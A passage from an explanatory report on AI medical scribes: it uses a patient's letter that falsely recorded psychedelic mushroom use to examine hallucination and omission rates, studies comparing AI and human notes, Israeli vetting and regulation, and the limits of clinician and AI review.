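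Asgari and colleagues classed 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) as major, meaning that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. They also found that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts had relevant content that the notes left out. These omissions were more common than hallucinations, but only 16.7% of them were major.

In 20 of the 191 sentences, the model speculated about the cause of a condition without support from the conversation. The suggestion in Green's letter that mushrooms could explain her bleeding would belong in this category if a language model wrote it.

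All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own clinical documentation product, and some of the prompts came from that product. The experiments used a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is several generations old. The rate is therefore a weak guide to current scribes, but it does show how much the result depends on the unit of measurement.

Suppose that every sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination. It then has a 98.53% chance of being free of one. If the sentences are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that a 30-sentence note is completely free of hallucinations is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 30 times. The chance of at least one is what remains:

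1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

If about one sentence in 68 contains a hallucination, more than a third of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. That length is realistic, since the notes in the study averaged 29 sentences. A vendor could truthfully advertise that over 98% of its sentences contain no hallucination, even though a patient has a substantial chance of finding one in her letter.

Errors probably aren't independent, however, because they tend to occur together. A poor recording can spoil several parts of a note, and one mistaken belief can lead to several false statements. Green's letter reportedly contained both the drug claim and an explanation of her bleeding that depended on it. If these were in separate sentences, one mistake produced two hallucinations.

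The hallucinations in the study by Asgari and colleagues were also unevenly spread across experiments. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, or about two per note. Those notes made up under 6% of the total but contained 28% of all the hallucinations. Another experiment with a different prompt produced only three hallucinations in 25 notes, or about one per eight notes. The overall average of 1.47% does not show how much the rate varied between set-ups.

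The same number of errors affects fewer notes when the errors cluster. The 191 false sentences could have appeared in at most 191 of the 450 notes, or 42%, and only if no note had more than one. The 36% estimate is close to that maximum, so the actual share was probably lower. Excluding the experiment with 54 hallucinations lowers the share of false sentences to about 1.1% and the estimate for a 30-sentence note to about 29%, assuming that experiment's notes were of typical length.

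The census also suggests that errors cluster in certain notes. If about 265 distinct errors had fallen at random across 565 notes, roughly 37% of the notes would have contained at least one. Only 31.3% had a verified error, and the gap is wider with the higher estimates of distinct errors. The worst note had 18 findings. The 31.3% is close to the 36% from the sentence calculation only by coincidence, because the census covers every type of error and the calculation covers only hallucinations.

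### How common is an invented drug history?

None of these studies gives a rate for false histories of drug use. Fox and colleagues sorted most of their findings into 17 groups, none about recreational drugs. The closest group is also the largest, with 111 findings on allergies and medicines, most of them serious. A smaller group of 20 findings covers advice the clinician never gave and patients' answers to questions nobody asked. These findings show that scribes do invent parts of a patient's history, but mostly more ordinary details than psychedelic mushroom use.

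The 618 findings could still include a false drug history, and anyone could search the released data for one, but failing to find one would prove little. If one note in 500 contained an invented drug habit, a random sample of 565 notes would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. The census is even weaker evidence because its notes came from only 142 consultations, often with several notes for each. Yet at that rate, a clinic that writes 100 notes a day would produce an average of one false drug history every five-day working week.

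Press coverage can't show how often AI scribes make errors either. Green's story made the news because the claim was so strange, while a letter that wrongly said a patient had no allergies might do more harm and attract no attention. The case shows only that a false drug history can reach a medical letter.

The kind of document also matters. The census covered notes from general practice and outpatient visits, whereas Green's letter came from a specialist after surgery and may have involved dictation. The census also didn't include notes that doctors wrote themselves from the same consultations, so it can't show whether scribes invent drug histories more often than doctors do.

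Current AI scribes make errors in a substantial share of raw drafts, including medicines that nobody mentioned and definite answers where the patient was inaudible. An AI scribe could therefore plausibly have produced the claim about Green, even though that particular error may be very rare. Measuring how rare it is would take thousands of real letters, the matching recordings, and reviewers who check specifically for statements about drug use. Researchers would have to arrange in advance to keep the recordings.

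## What did Clalit's head of innovation say about AI errors, and how does Israel vet such tools?

"Every AI-based tool will err at a certain rate," Ran Balicer says in the subheading of גפן's Hebrew article on Green's story for ynet. His comment is hard to dispute, given how often AI drafts contain errors. Balicer is deputy director-general and head of innovation at Clalit Health Services, one of Israel's health funds, which insure their members and provide much of their care. Clalit has about 5 million members and is Israel's largest healthcare system, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site.

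Balicer's comment is about AI in general, and in it he neither gives an error rate nor blames AI for the mistake in Green's letter. In the subheading of Gefen's English version, unnamed experts warn more specifically that such tools can omit, alter or make up details. The Hebrew subheading adds that Israel is testing similar tools while trying to ensure there are controls to prevent cases like Green's. If Balicer is right, controls can make such cases rarer but can't rule them out.

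### Balicer's wider case for medical AI

Balicer chaired a national summit on AI in health and afterward wrote an opinion article, *Responsible AI-driven healthcare*. In it, he concedes that chatbots are notoriously unreliable and that medicine has a far smaller margin for error than most fields. He worries about both hallucinations and bias. For example, doctors misdiagnose heart disease in women more often than in men, and a system that learns from their records could repeat the pattern.

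He mainly argues that refusing to adopt better tools is also dangerous. He calls this "Status Quo Risk" and thinks public debate neglects it. He cites an OECD working paper that estimates about 15% of diagnoses in developed countries are wrong, late or inaccurate, at a cost of about 17.5% of health spending. He also argues that people forgive a human mistake much more readily than the same mistake by a machine.

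The OECD estimate supports the use of AI in diagnosis better than it supports AI scribes. A scribe's job is to record what the doctor concluded, so a high rate of misdiagnosis doesn't show that doctors need one. The equivalent argument for scribes would start from how many errors doctors make when they write notes themselves.

Balicer's point about forgiveness fits Green's case better. If the urologist had confused two patients while dictating, the story would probably not have reached the foreign press. But one reason to be stricter with software is that a fault in a popular AI scribe can recur in every clinic that uses it, whereas a careless doctor affects only their own patients.

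Clalit's success with AI comes mostly from machine learning systems that identify patients who may need a test or treatment. Its family doctors act on more than 100,000 of the systems' recommendations a month. Balicer writes that Clalit focused from the beginning on this kind of machine learning, which avoids the hallucinations of generative AI.

One model searches 25 years of patient records for people who may have undiagnosed hepatitis C. It helped find 38 carriers among about 500 people considered at risk, whereas a mass screening of about 50,000 people had found only dozens. A blood test shows whether the model was right about a patient, but a disputed sentence in a medical letter is rarely so easy to check.

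Balicer recommends treating AI like a colleague or trainee who needs supervision, accountability and clear boundaries. In a Ben-Gurion University profile, he also expects AI to strengthen doctors rather than replace them, at least for the foreseeable future. The comparison with a trainee is useful, but it doesn't fit the part of the case that mattered most to Green. A supervisor can ask a trainee where a strange statement came from, whereas Green's urologist tried to find out and couldn't.

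### How doctors' own notes compare

Balicer's sentence doesn't show that any particular error rate is acceptable. It is equally true whether a scribe falsely records a drug habit in one note in 100 or one in a million. To decide whether to use a scribe, a clinic needs to know how the drafts compare with the notes its doctors would otherwise write, how much harm the errors could do, and how many of them clinicians catch.

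Doctors' notes contain errors too, and several recent studies have compared them with AI drafts. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. An AI scribe from the American company Suki drafted a note for each visit. A physician from the same specialty, who had not treated the patient, wrote another note from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians graded both notes without knowing which was which.

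The graders found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They rated the physicians' notes as slightly more accurate and much more succinct, and the AI notes as more thorough and better organised. The physicians' notes scored an average of 4.25 out of 5, and the AI notes 4.20. Despite the AI notes' higher hallucination rate, the graders preferred the AI note overall 47% of the time and the physician's 39% of the time.

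On these figures, clinicians would have to fully correct about 35% of the AI notes that contain hallucinations to bring the AI rate down to that of the physicians:

(31 − 20) / 31 ≈ 0.35

That is a modest target, but the calculation treats all hallucinations as equally serious, and Palm and colleagues did not grade their severity. It also assumes that reviewers add no errors.

Suki staff helped write the study, so the company had an interest in a good result, although the hallucination figures count against its product. The researchers excluded recordings with very poor sound, which probably helped the software. One physician per specialty wrote all the comparison notes, so an unusually good or bad writer could have a large effect on the results. The two graders in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the physician's note in 88% and 65% of cases, while the two in cardiology preferred the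 AI note in 70% and 50%. The notes date from October 2024, and the researchers describe them as somewhat outdated.

Clinicians wrote much better notes than AI scribes in a study that Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, HealthDay (2026) reported. The researchers worked with the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to American veterans, and used recordings of five simulated primary-care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from the recordings, according to UW Medicine. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing their source.

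The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The medical reference service epocrates reports averages of 42.2 out of 50 for human notes and 34.8 for AI notes in a chest-pain case, and 38.4 and 32.8 in a heart-failure case. The widest gap was in a back-pain case with background noise, where human notes averaged 43.8 and AI notes 20.3. NEJM Clinician notes that two recordings included accented speech and that the patient and clinician wore masks in one. The AI scribes had particular trouble with noise and masks, according to The Hospitalist.

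AI notes scored lower on all ten qualities the raters assessed, with the largest gaps in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The gap for freedom from hallucination was smaller, at 0.9 points, according to a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Invented statements were therefore only part of the problem, and probably not the largest part.

Five simulated visits are a narrow test, and the researchers could not interpret the results for individual products. The average across 11 scribes is also a poor guide to how well the best one performs, and a careful clinic would try to buy the best one.

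By contrast, an Australian study published in the same month found that AI scribes' notes scored higher than GPs' own. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, ran four AI scribes during four simulated consultations with GPs, who typed their own notes as they would at work. Three other GPs watched videos of the consultations and scored the notes. The human notes averaged 38 out of 50, while the four scribes averaged 40, 44, 44 and 45.

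With only four consultations, the overall difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.071). The raters also disagreed widely, with one giving the human notes an average of 27 and another 46.

Different working conditions may explain much of the conflict between these results. The clinicians in the American study wrote from a recording and had no patient to look after. The Australian GPs had to question a patient, think and type in the same few minutes, which is closer to ordinary practice and makes it easier to leave things out.

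Memon and colleagues made a similar comparison for 18 real appointments at specialist clinics on Australia's Gold Coast. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes scored higher mainly for organisation and thoroughness, and slightly lower for accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. Of the four studies, this one has the setting closest to Green's appointment, but it is also small.

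| Study | Visits | How people wrote their notes | Human score | AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues | 97 real | From a recording and transcript | 4.25 of 5 | 4.20 of 5 |
| Reddy and colleagues | 5 simulated | From a recording | 38.4 to 43.8 of 50 in three cases | 20.3 to 34.8 of 50 in the same cases |
| Foo and colleagues | 4 simulated | During the consultation | 38 of 50 | 40 to 45 of 50 |
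| Memon and colleagues | 18 real | In the clinic's usual way | 34.6 of 40 | 37.06 of 40 |

People did better than AI when they could work from a recording, but worse when their notes came from a normal or realistic consultation. Four studies are too few to establish a rule, but the second comparison is more relevant to a clinic because few doctors have time to replay their appointments.

### When a doctor "hallucinates"

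Foo and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination if a rater could not verify it from the conversation, so a hallucination in a physician's note was not necessarily something the doctor had invented. By that standard, the physicians' notes did worse than those of three of the four AI scribes.

Their examples are quite mild. A GP recorded a high body mass index when only the patient's weight had come up in the conversation. In another note, "let's get some blood tests done" became an order for specific tests, including a liver function test. A third note included a plan to discuss alcohol at the next visit, though the GP had not said this aloud.

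These statements were probably true, because the GP could see the patient and knew which tests to order, whereas the claim in Green's letter was false. Counting both in the same category makes doctors look less reliable than they are. Doctors writing from a recording can also add correct inferences that nobody said aloud, so some of the 20% in the study by Palm and colleagues may be such inferences. Fox and colleagues make a related objection: if a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, its results reflect the standard as much as the product.

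The quality scores have a different weakness. All four studies used versions of the same rating scale, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two raters used the scale to score 220 emergency-department notes. The correlation between their scores was only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. A gap of a point or two between human and AI notes may therefore depend mainly on who rated them.

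A note can also score well overall despite containing a dangerous sentence. The ten-part version of the scale gives each quality between one and five points, so organisation counts as much as accuracy, even though a patient would much rather have a badly organised letter than a false drug history. If a rater gave Green's letter the lowest mark for accuracy and for freedom from hallucination, and full marks for the other eight qualities, it would score 42 out of 50, four points more than the average human note in the Australian study.

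There is still a good case for AI scribes. In the two comparisons with ordinary notes, the scribes produced more thorough records, and omitting an allergy can be as dangerous as inventing one. A clinic that stopped using its scribe after a case like Green's might have fewer invented details in its notes but leave out more information.

There is also better evidence on how scribes affect doctors than the uncontrolled burnout study that Gefen cites. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with usual documentation. According to Fox and colleagues, the trial was randomised, and the doctors with scribes saw patients in 48,349 visits. Both scribes brought some improvement in measures related to burnout, but they had mixed effects on documentation time and continued to produce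 clinically significant inaccuracies. The trial relied on surveys to learn about errors, so it can't show how many there were.

The benefit to doctors is therefore moderate, and it doesn't determine how much risk patients should bear in return. A clinic can improve the balance of benefit and risk by choosing a product carefully and checking on it after it goes into use.

### OPTICA, Clalit's checklist

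Clalit chooses and checks AI products using a procedure called OPTICA (Organizational PerspecTIve Checklist for AI solutions adoption). Ynetnews' *WHO highlights Clalit AI safety model as global healthcare benchmark* (2026) describes a checklist of 77 items in 13 sections, covering four domains: clinical suitability, data assessment, development and performance evaluation, and deployment and monitoring planning. Five kinds of participant must take part, including a clinical expert and the person in charge of the organisation's AI infrastructure.

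Balicer told Ynetnews that every AI product intended for use at Clalit goes through "up to 77 items". These cover safety, privacy, accuracy and monitoring over the years, "because the product itself may change". The accuracy and monitoring items are most relevant to an error like the one in Green's record. The table illustrates each area with questions that her case raises, which are not Clalit's wording.

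| OPTICA domain | A question that Green's case raises |
|---|---|
| Clinical suitability | Does the product suit a surgeon who dictates letters after an operation? |
| Data assessment | Which recordings, old letters and notes can the software draw on when it writes? |
| Development and performance evaluation | How often do drafts contain a medical history that the patient never gave? |
| Deployment and monitoring planning | When a patient reports an error, can the clinic trace where it arose? |

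Green's urologist could not answer the fourth question. A clinic can prepare for it by deciding in advance how long to keep the transcript and first draft, and who will examine them after a complaint.

Monitoring is especially important for rare errors, because a test before launch will usually miss them. If an AI scribe added a false drug habit to one note in 500, a health organisation that checked 100 drafts before approving it would miss the problem about four times in five, even if reviewers recognised every error in those drafts. To find such errors after launch, someone would have to compare samples of notes with recordings or make it easy for patients to report mistakes.

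A scribe that passed its first test can also get worse if the company replaces its language model, and the old test results may not apply to the new version. Clalit has experience with a similar problem in medical imaging, where it runs algorithms from several vendors on a platform from the Israeli company Aidoc. A World Health Organization (WHO) report on AI in European health systems covered that project. According to Ynetnews, the lessons included appointing clinicians to take responsibility for the system and continuing to monitor it after every equipment upgrade.

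The same WHO report presents OPTICA as one of four leading approaches to evaluating AI. This is a significant endorsement of the design, but it doesn't show that the checklist reduces errors. Balicer points out that leading journals have published it and international bodies have cited it, but he doesn't compare error rates before and after Clalit introduced it, or between Clalit and organisations that don't use it. As Clalit's head of innovation, he is also not a neutral judge of its own checklist.

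OPTICA at least requires people with different expertise to examine a product before doctors use it. Ontario's selection process was also formal, but it gave accuracy so little weight that products that made serious mistakes passed. A long checklist could fail the same way if a product can do badly on the accuracy items and still be approved.

### AI scribes in Israel

Assuta Medical Centers, a private hospital network in Israel, is developing an assistant for doctors with Microsoft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Assuta, Microsoft develop AI doctors' assistant to transcribe, document visits*, published in August 2026. Before an appointment, the system is supposed to read the patient's record and summarise earlier diagnoses, medicines, tests and treatments. After the necessary approvals, it will listen during the visit and then draft a document with the patient's complaints and history,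 the examination findings, and the doctor's assessment and recommendations. It may later help to schedule tests and follow-up visits.

Assuta plans to require doctors to review, correct and approve each document before it enters the record. Doctors will remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment. During development, medical teams review the results and mark errors. According to The Jerusalem Post, the developers will have to prevent missing details, confusion between patients and invented information.

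With access to the patient's record, the software could catch some of these errors by checking surprising statements against the patient's history. But if the record already contained a false drug history, the assistant might present it to every doctor the patient saw afterwards.

Assuta hopes the project will save hundreds of hours of doctors' work a month, which could allow shorter visits and more patients per day without reducing the time for conversation. But doctors also need time to review the drafts carefully. If the clinic fills all the saved time with new appointments, doctors will have more drafts to check and no extra time to check them.

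Leumit Health Services, another Israeli health fund, plans a mental health care tool that would record therapy sessions, with the patient's consent and without identifying details, and use AI to summarise them. Ynetnews' *Doctors are using AI, but data is lacking* reported that Adam Arutz, Leumit's head of information security, presented the plan at an earlier hearing of the Health Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Arutz said that Leumit puts strict controls on data in its internal AI tools, and named professional errors caused by overreliance on AI as a key risk. An invented statement could be particularly damaging here, because conversations in therapy often touch on drugs, self-harm and family conflict.

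The hearing also showed that the authorities knew little about doctors' use of AI. Lema'anchem, a medical charity, had asked for action after what its chairman described as several incidents in which misuse of AI put patients' lives at risk. Liron Zohar, deputy head of the Health Ministry's technology division, said a ministry review had found no harm from doctors' use of AI, but acknowledged there might be some. The ministry had no dedicated budget for introducing AI.

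A review that finds no cases is weak evidence of safety when errors are hard to see. Green's case was discovered only because she read a letter addressed to another doctor and then complained. A health ministry that waited for reports of harm would never learn of a false sentence that no patient had read.

The committee's acting chairman, Ron Katz, asked the ministry for an anonymous survey of doctors that would include whether they tell patients when they use AI. Katz also requested a joint task force to write guidelines. The Israeli Medical Association was already drafting its own ethical guidance.

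Several speakers warned against regulating too heavily. Lilach Tzuler, Clalit's head of medical technologies and digital health, said that the field was "not chaotic" because regulated AI devices already existed, and that doctors needed room to explore open tools such as ChatGPT before heavy regulation arrived. She argued that doctors had long used Google with critical judgment. Unlike a Google search, however, an AI tool can draft a letter about the patient, and a doctor who overlooks a doubtful sentence in the draft ends up signing it.

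### The Health Ministry's block on outside AI tools

*Israel blocks hospital AI tools* (Hadar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Health Ministry blocked access to outside AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, from computers connected to the networks of government-run hospitals. The ministry had issued a directive on the subject in March, when cyber threats against the health system were increasing. It says it is working on security measures that would allow broader use of AI on hospital computers.

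The block is a security measure, not a judgment on the accuracy of AI scribes. But it affects medical letters, because a doctor can use a general chatbot to turn rough notes into a finished letter. At the Knesset hearing, Lema'anchem's president, Yosef Press, objected to doctors issuing discharge letters based solely on AI.

Doctors told Hadar that the block had only moved AI use elsewhere. One hospital physician carries a personal laptop because the hospital blocks so many websites, and pays for some of the AI tools on it. The physician doesn't use them for diagnosis, but says they cut the time needed for a presentation to a third and for a grant application to a tenth.

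Shahar Shelly, who directs the neurology department at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, accepts that the block stops attackers from using these tools to get into the hospital network. But Shelly argues that it doesn't protect patients from bad AI advice or prevent leaks of their data, since a doctor can upload the same information from a phone. In Shelly's view, the block moves the most sensitive uses to where the hospital can't see them and shifts responsibility from the health system to individual doctors.

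Hadar's evidence comes from interviews, so it can't show how many doctors switched to their own devices or stopped using AI. Shelly's estimate that the effect on doctors who want the tools is "close to zero" is an informed opinion. Still, the concern about visibility is serious for a case like Green's. If a doctor drafts a letter with a chatbot on a personal phone, the hospital has no transcript, first draft or log of edits. A checklist such as OPTICA can't help, because it applies only to products an organisation knows it is using.

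Shelly has also suggested that approved tools leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete alone, warning that doctors' ability to think without help could atrophy. שחף (2026), in *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans err more"), reports the suggestion from a conference talk about Shaked, an AI system that Shelly developed at Rambam to help doctors make decisions.

A scribe could similarly draft the history and the plan but leave the assessment blank, so that the doctor has to write any explanation of the patient's symptoms. Green's urologist would then have had to type the suggestion that psychedelic mushrooms caused the bleeding, and might have stopped to ask where the mention of mushrooms came from.

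## Why might a doctor's check miss such an error?

Rebecca Green thinks a proper reading of the letter before it went out could have caught the mistake, and in this case she is probably right. A mention of psychedelic mushrooms is unusual in a urologist's letter, and a doctor who remembered the patient would have had good reason to question it.

Gefen does not report whether anyone read the letter before it left the clinic, and the published parts of the urologist's reply don't mention a check. The urologist may have skimmed the letter, sent it unread, or left the check to a member of staff, who could have corrected the spelling but would not have known that the drug history was false. If she did read it and missed the claim, the general weaknesses of clinician review could explain why.

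### Why a false statement can survive a reading

Some AI errors are hard to overlook. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. The cardiologists using it also caught a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, which was outside their remit.

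Other errors look like good medical writing. In one consultation in the census by Fox and colleagues, a patient said the pain had "started yesterday", and the note gave its start as "mid-morning on August 9, 2026". A doctor could easily mistake the extra detail for careful record-keeping. Fox and colleagues expect reviewers who scan for anything odd to miss errors like this, although they did not test that.

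The claim about Green falls between these extremes. The mention of mushrooms was surprising, but because the letter linked them to her bleeding, someone reading quickly might have assumed that the urologist had asked about drugs and drawn a conclusion from her answer.

A reader can spot "plant care" from the page alone, but catching a false drug history means checking the page against the transcript, the patient or a memory of the visit, and memory fades. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians assessed some of their own AI drafts. They typically started an assessment 3.9 hours after the visit, and in a quarter of cases more than 21 hours after. Green's urologist may have had to think back much further, because the letter followed an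 operation and the recorded appointment was Green's first.

A visit is harder to remember when the doctor has seen many other patients that day. The busiest physician in the Davis pilot produced 809 AI notes in two months, or about 18 per working day. A doctor who checked them all in the evening would have to remember what each of 18 patients had said about their medicines, alcohol and drugs.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even a doctor who knows that scribes make mistakes. Physicians in the Davis pilot had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed. A doctor who checks every draft closely will often find nothing wrong and may start to read faster. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a workshop held by the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, described clinicians checking less as a product proves reliable.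 If the delegates are right, doctors will catch fewer of the errors that remain in a more accurate scribe's drafts, which will offset some of the benefit of its accuracy.

Omissions are also hard to catch because they leave nothing on the page to question. A letter that leaves out a patient's aspirin allergy can look exactly like a letter about someone with no allergies. The doctor has to remember the allergy unprompted and notice that it is missing.

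### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Little direct evidence shows what doctors miss when they sign AI-drafted notes. Fox and colleagues counted the errors in drafts but did not measure how many a signing clinician would catch. They call measuring this the obvious next step.

The closest experiment used AI-drafted messages to patients instead of medical letters. Biro and colleagues planted errors in the drafts and had physicians review them. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and a similar share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the census.

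Those physicians did not have the source document in front of them. A urologist checking her own letter would at least have met the patient, so she might do better. Fox and colleagues also collected results from other kinds of review:

| Review task | Result |
|---|---|
| Physicians checked AI-drafted patient messages without the source document | Caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors |
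| Clinicians looked for omissions with the source document beside them | Caught 50.4% of omissions |
| Twelve radiologists looked for missing words that the surrounding text gave away | Caught 42% to 92%, with an average of 61.8% |
| Two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained an error | Judged 81% and 69% of texts correctly |

The tasks differ too much for the table to give a general catch rate. The last row also counts the times a physician correctly called a text error-free, so it isn't purely a catch rate. But reviewers in every study fell well short of catching everything, even though they knew that checking was their task. A doctor signing letters between appointments has more distractions and may do worse.

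In the company study, unaided clinicians found errors in far fewer AI notes than an automated reviewer did, which also suggests that doctors can miss errors when they check notes. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been false alarms or trivial, so the gap doesn't show how many real errors the clinicians missed.

### How much do doctors edit AI drafts?

Doctors correct their AI drafts by very different amounts. In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 of these notes. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

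Doctors may have read the notes they didn't edit. The physicians had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed, so the 14.9% left unedited could all have needed no correction. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of attention. A doctor who deleted a ten-word claim about mushrooms from a 400-word letter would change only about 2.5% of the words, while one who rewrote half the letter for style could still leave the claim in.

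Taylor and colleagues gave the physicians a short form that asked about invented information (hallucinations), omissions, bias, and details from the conversation that the AI had misused. The physicians reported hallucinations in 11.5% of 356 drafts and judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

One draft wrongly stated that a patient was on methadone, an opioid prescribed for pain and for opioid addiction. Another listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Both errors closely resemble the one in Green's case, and the physicians caught them. But these physicians had volunteered to look for errors, and they could report only the ones they noticed, so the figures don't show how many they missed.

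Doctors also correct the part of the record where the mushroom claim would belong. The Irvine researchers who interviewed clinicians about their edits also compared the AI drafts of 200 notes, two of them from urology, with the final versions by 73 clinicians (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*). They sorted the changes into 713 units, each of which could involve several subjects. Tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3% and medicines in 27.3%. Social context, which includes drug use, work and living situation, came up in 17.8%.

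Most of these edits changed the medical content rather than the style, and some removed symptoms that nothing in the visit supported. This is good evidence that the clinicians were reading for substance. But the researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, and they compared each draft with the final note rather than with the conversation. An error that stayed in both versions would not appear as an edit, so the study can't show what the clinicians missed.

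### Careful checking and the time a scribe saves

Careful checking takes some of the time and effort that scribes are meant to save. Gefen cites a fall in burnout from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Those figures come from a study of six American health systems that Olson and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025.

The participants also said that writing notes took less mental effort, and their ratings improved by 2.64 points on a ten-point scale, epocrates reports. But the study had no control group. Some participants may have joined at an especially bad time and felt better a month later anyway, and others may have rated the tool generously because they hoped it would work.

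Later randomised trials provide better evidence of a benefit, although a smaller one. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. After two months, physicians with Nabla had cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group. The 1.7% reduction with DAX was small enough to be due to chance.

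Work exhaustion scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla compared with the control group, though the Nabla result could be due to chance. The researchers say larger trials are needed to confirm the effects on burnout. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the effects might have been larger with more use.

UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second trial, in which 66 clinicians in Wisconsin started using an AI scribe in three randomly assigned waves. Burnout scores fell by a clinically meaningful amount, but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360.

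The largest of these studies of time savings wasn't randomised. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions and compared the 1,809 who adopted a scribe with those who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in those eight hours, the saving per patient is:

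16 minutes / 20 = 48 seconds

The average saving of 48 seconds per draft already accounts for whatever checking the doctors did, so another 48 seconds of checking would have eliminated it. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds to read a 400-word letter once, without looking anything up. Doctors who already read every draft in full can keep the saving, but those who skim would lose some or all of it if they read each draft in full.

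An extra minute might still be worthwhile if the scribe makes the work less tiring. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, senior author of the five-institution study, says in the health system's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the modest time savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Doctors may benefit mainly from not having to type during the conversation or write each note from scratch. A clinic could keep those benefits while giving doctors more time to check. In the study, adopters saw only half an extra patient a week, so most of the saved time apparently didn't go into more appointments.

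The time savings also vary between studies. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but the results differed considerably and the studies were generally of low quality. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that, in a comparison of 710 emergency visits, physicians wrote more of the note and spent longer on it with an AI scribe than with a human one. A human scribe can ask the doctor to clarify an unclear remark before writing it down.

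### Transcript links and warnings about doubtful passages

Better design could make a short check more effective. For example, the software could link each sentence in the draft to the part of the transcript it came from. A doctor who clicked on the mushroom claim and found no source could delete it. If the link led to a remark about mushrooms, the doctor could see who seemed to have made it and in what context.

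The evidence that links help doctors catch errors is indirect. Clinicians with the source document caught about half of omissions, while physicians without one caught at most about a third of planted errors. This suggests that seeing the source may help, but the two studies involved different tasks and neither tested links. Links can show that a sentence has no support, but they can't reveal an omission, such as a missing allergy, because there is no sentence to click on. If speech recognition put the mushrooms into the transcript, the link would seem to confirm the error unless the doctor could also play the audio.

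A scribe could also mark passages that were hard to hear or that it had to guess. If the note with the invented aspirin allergy in the census had said "answer inaudible" instead, the doctor would have known to ask again. Whisper's internal activity differs between speech and other sounds, which suggests that software could detect at least some doubtful passages.

The warning would have to remain after a language model turns a patchy transcript into smooth prose. Software can also assign high confidence to wrong text, so the most dangerous errors might carry no warning. If a scribe marked ten passages in every letter, doctors would probably learn to ignore the marks. The editing studies at Davis and Irvine did not test whether such marks help doctors catch more errors.

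### A second AI as the checker

A clinic could have another AI model compare each draft with the transcript before the doctor sees it. Fox and colleagues tested this in their companion paper, and the results were encouraging for catching invented statements but poor for catching omissions. Their company sells evaluation tools, but they openly described the weaknesses of such tools, including their company's own.

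The researchers checked and repaired a set of notes until they were as complete as possible, then made copies with one planted error each. They removed a fact in 298 copies and added or altered one in 202. They then tested eight versions of an AI checker, which differed in what the model had to look for, how it answered and how many times it was asked.

The first test was whether the checker gave the flawed copy a worse score than the clean original. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and a perfect checker would get 1. The eight versions got between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

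In practice a clinic has only one version of the note, and the checker must decide whether to flag it. The simplest checker was a model from OpenAI's GPT family, asked once whether the transcript supported everything in the note. It flagged 84.0% of notes with added or altered content, but only 9.6% of notes with an omission, hardly more than the 8.9% of clean notes it flagged. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, flagging 92.6% of notes with added or altered content, 13.0% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes, but it too flagged omissions far less often than additions or alterations.

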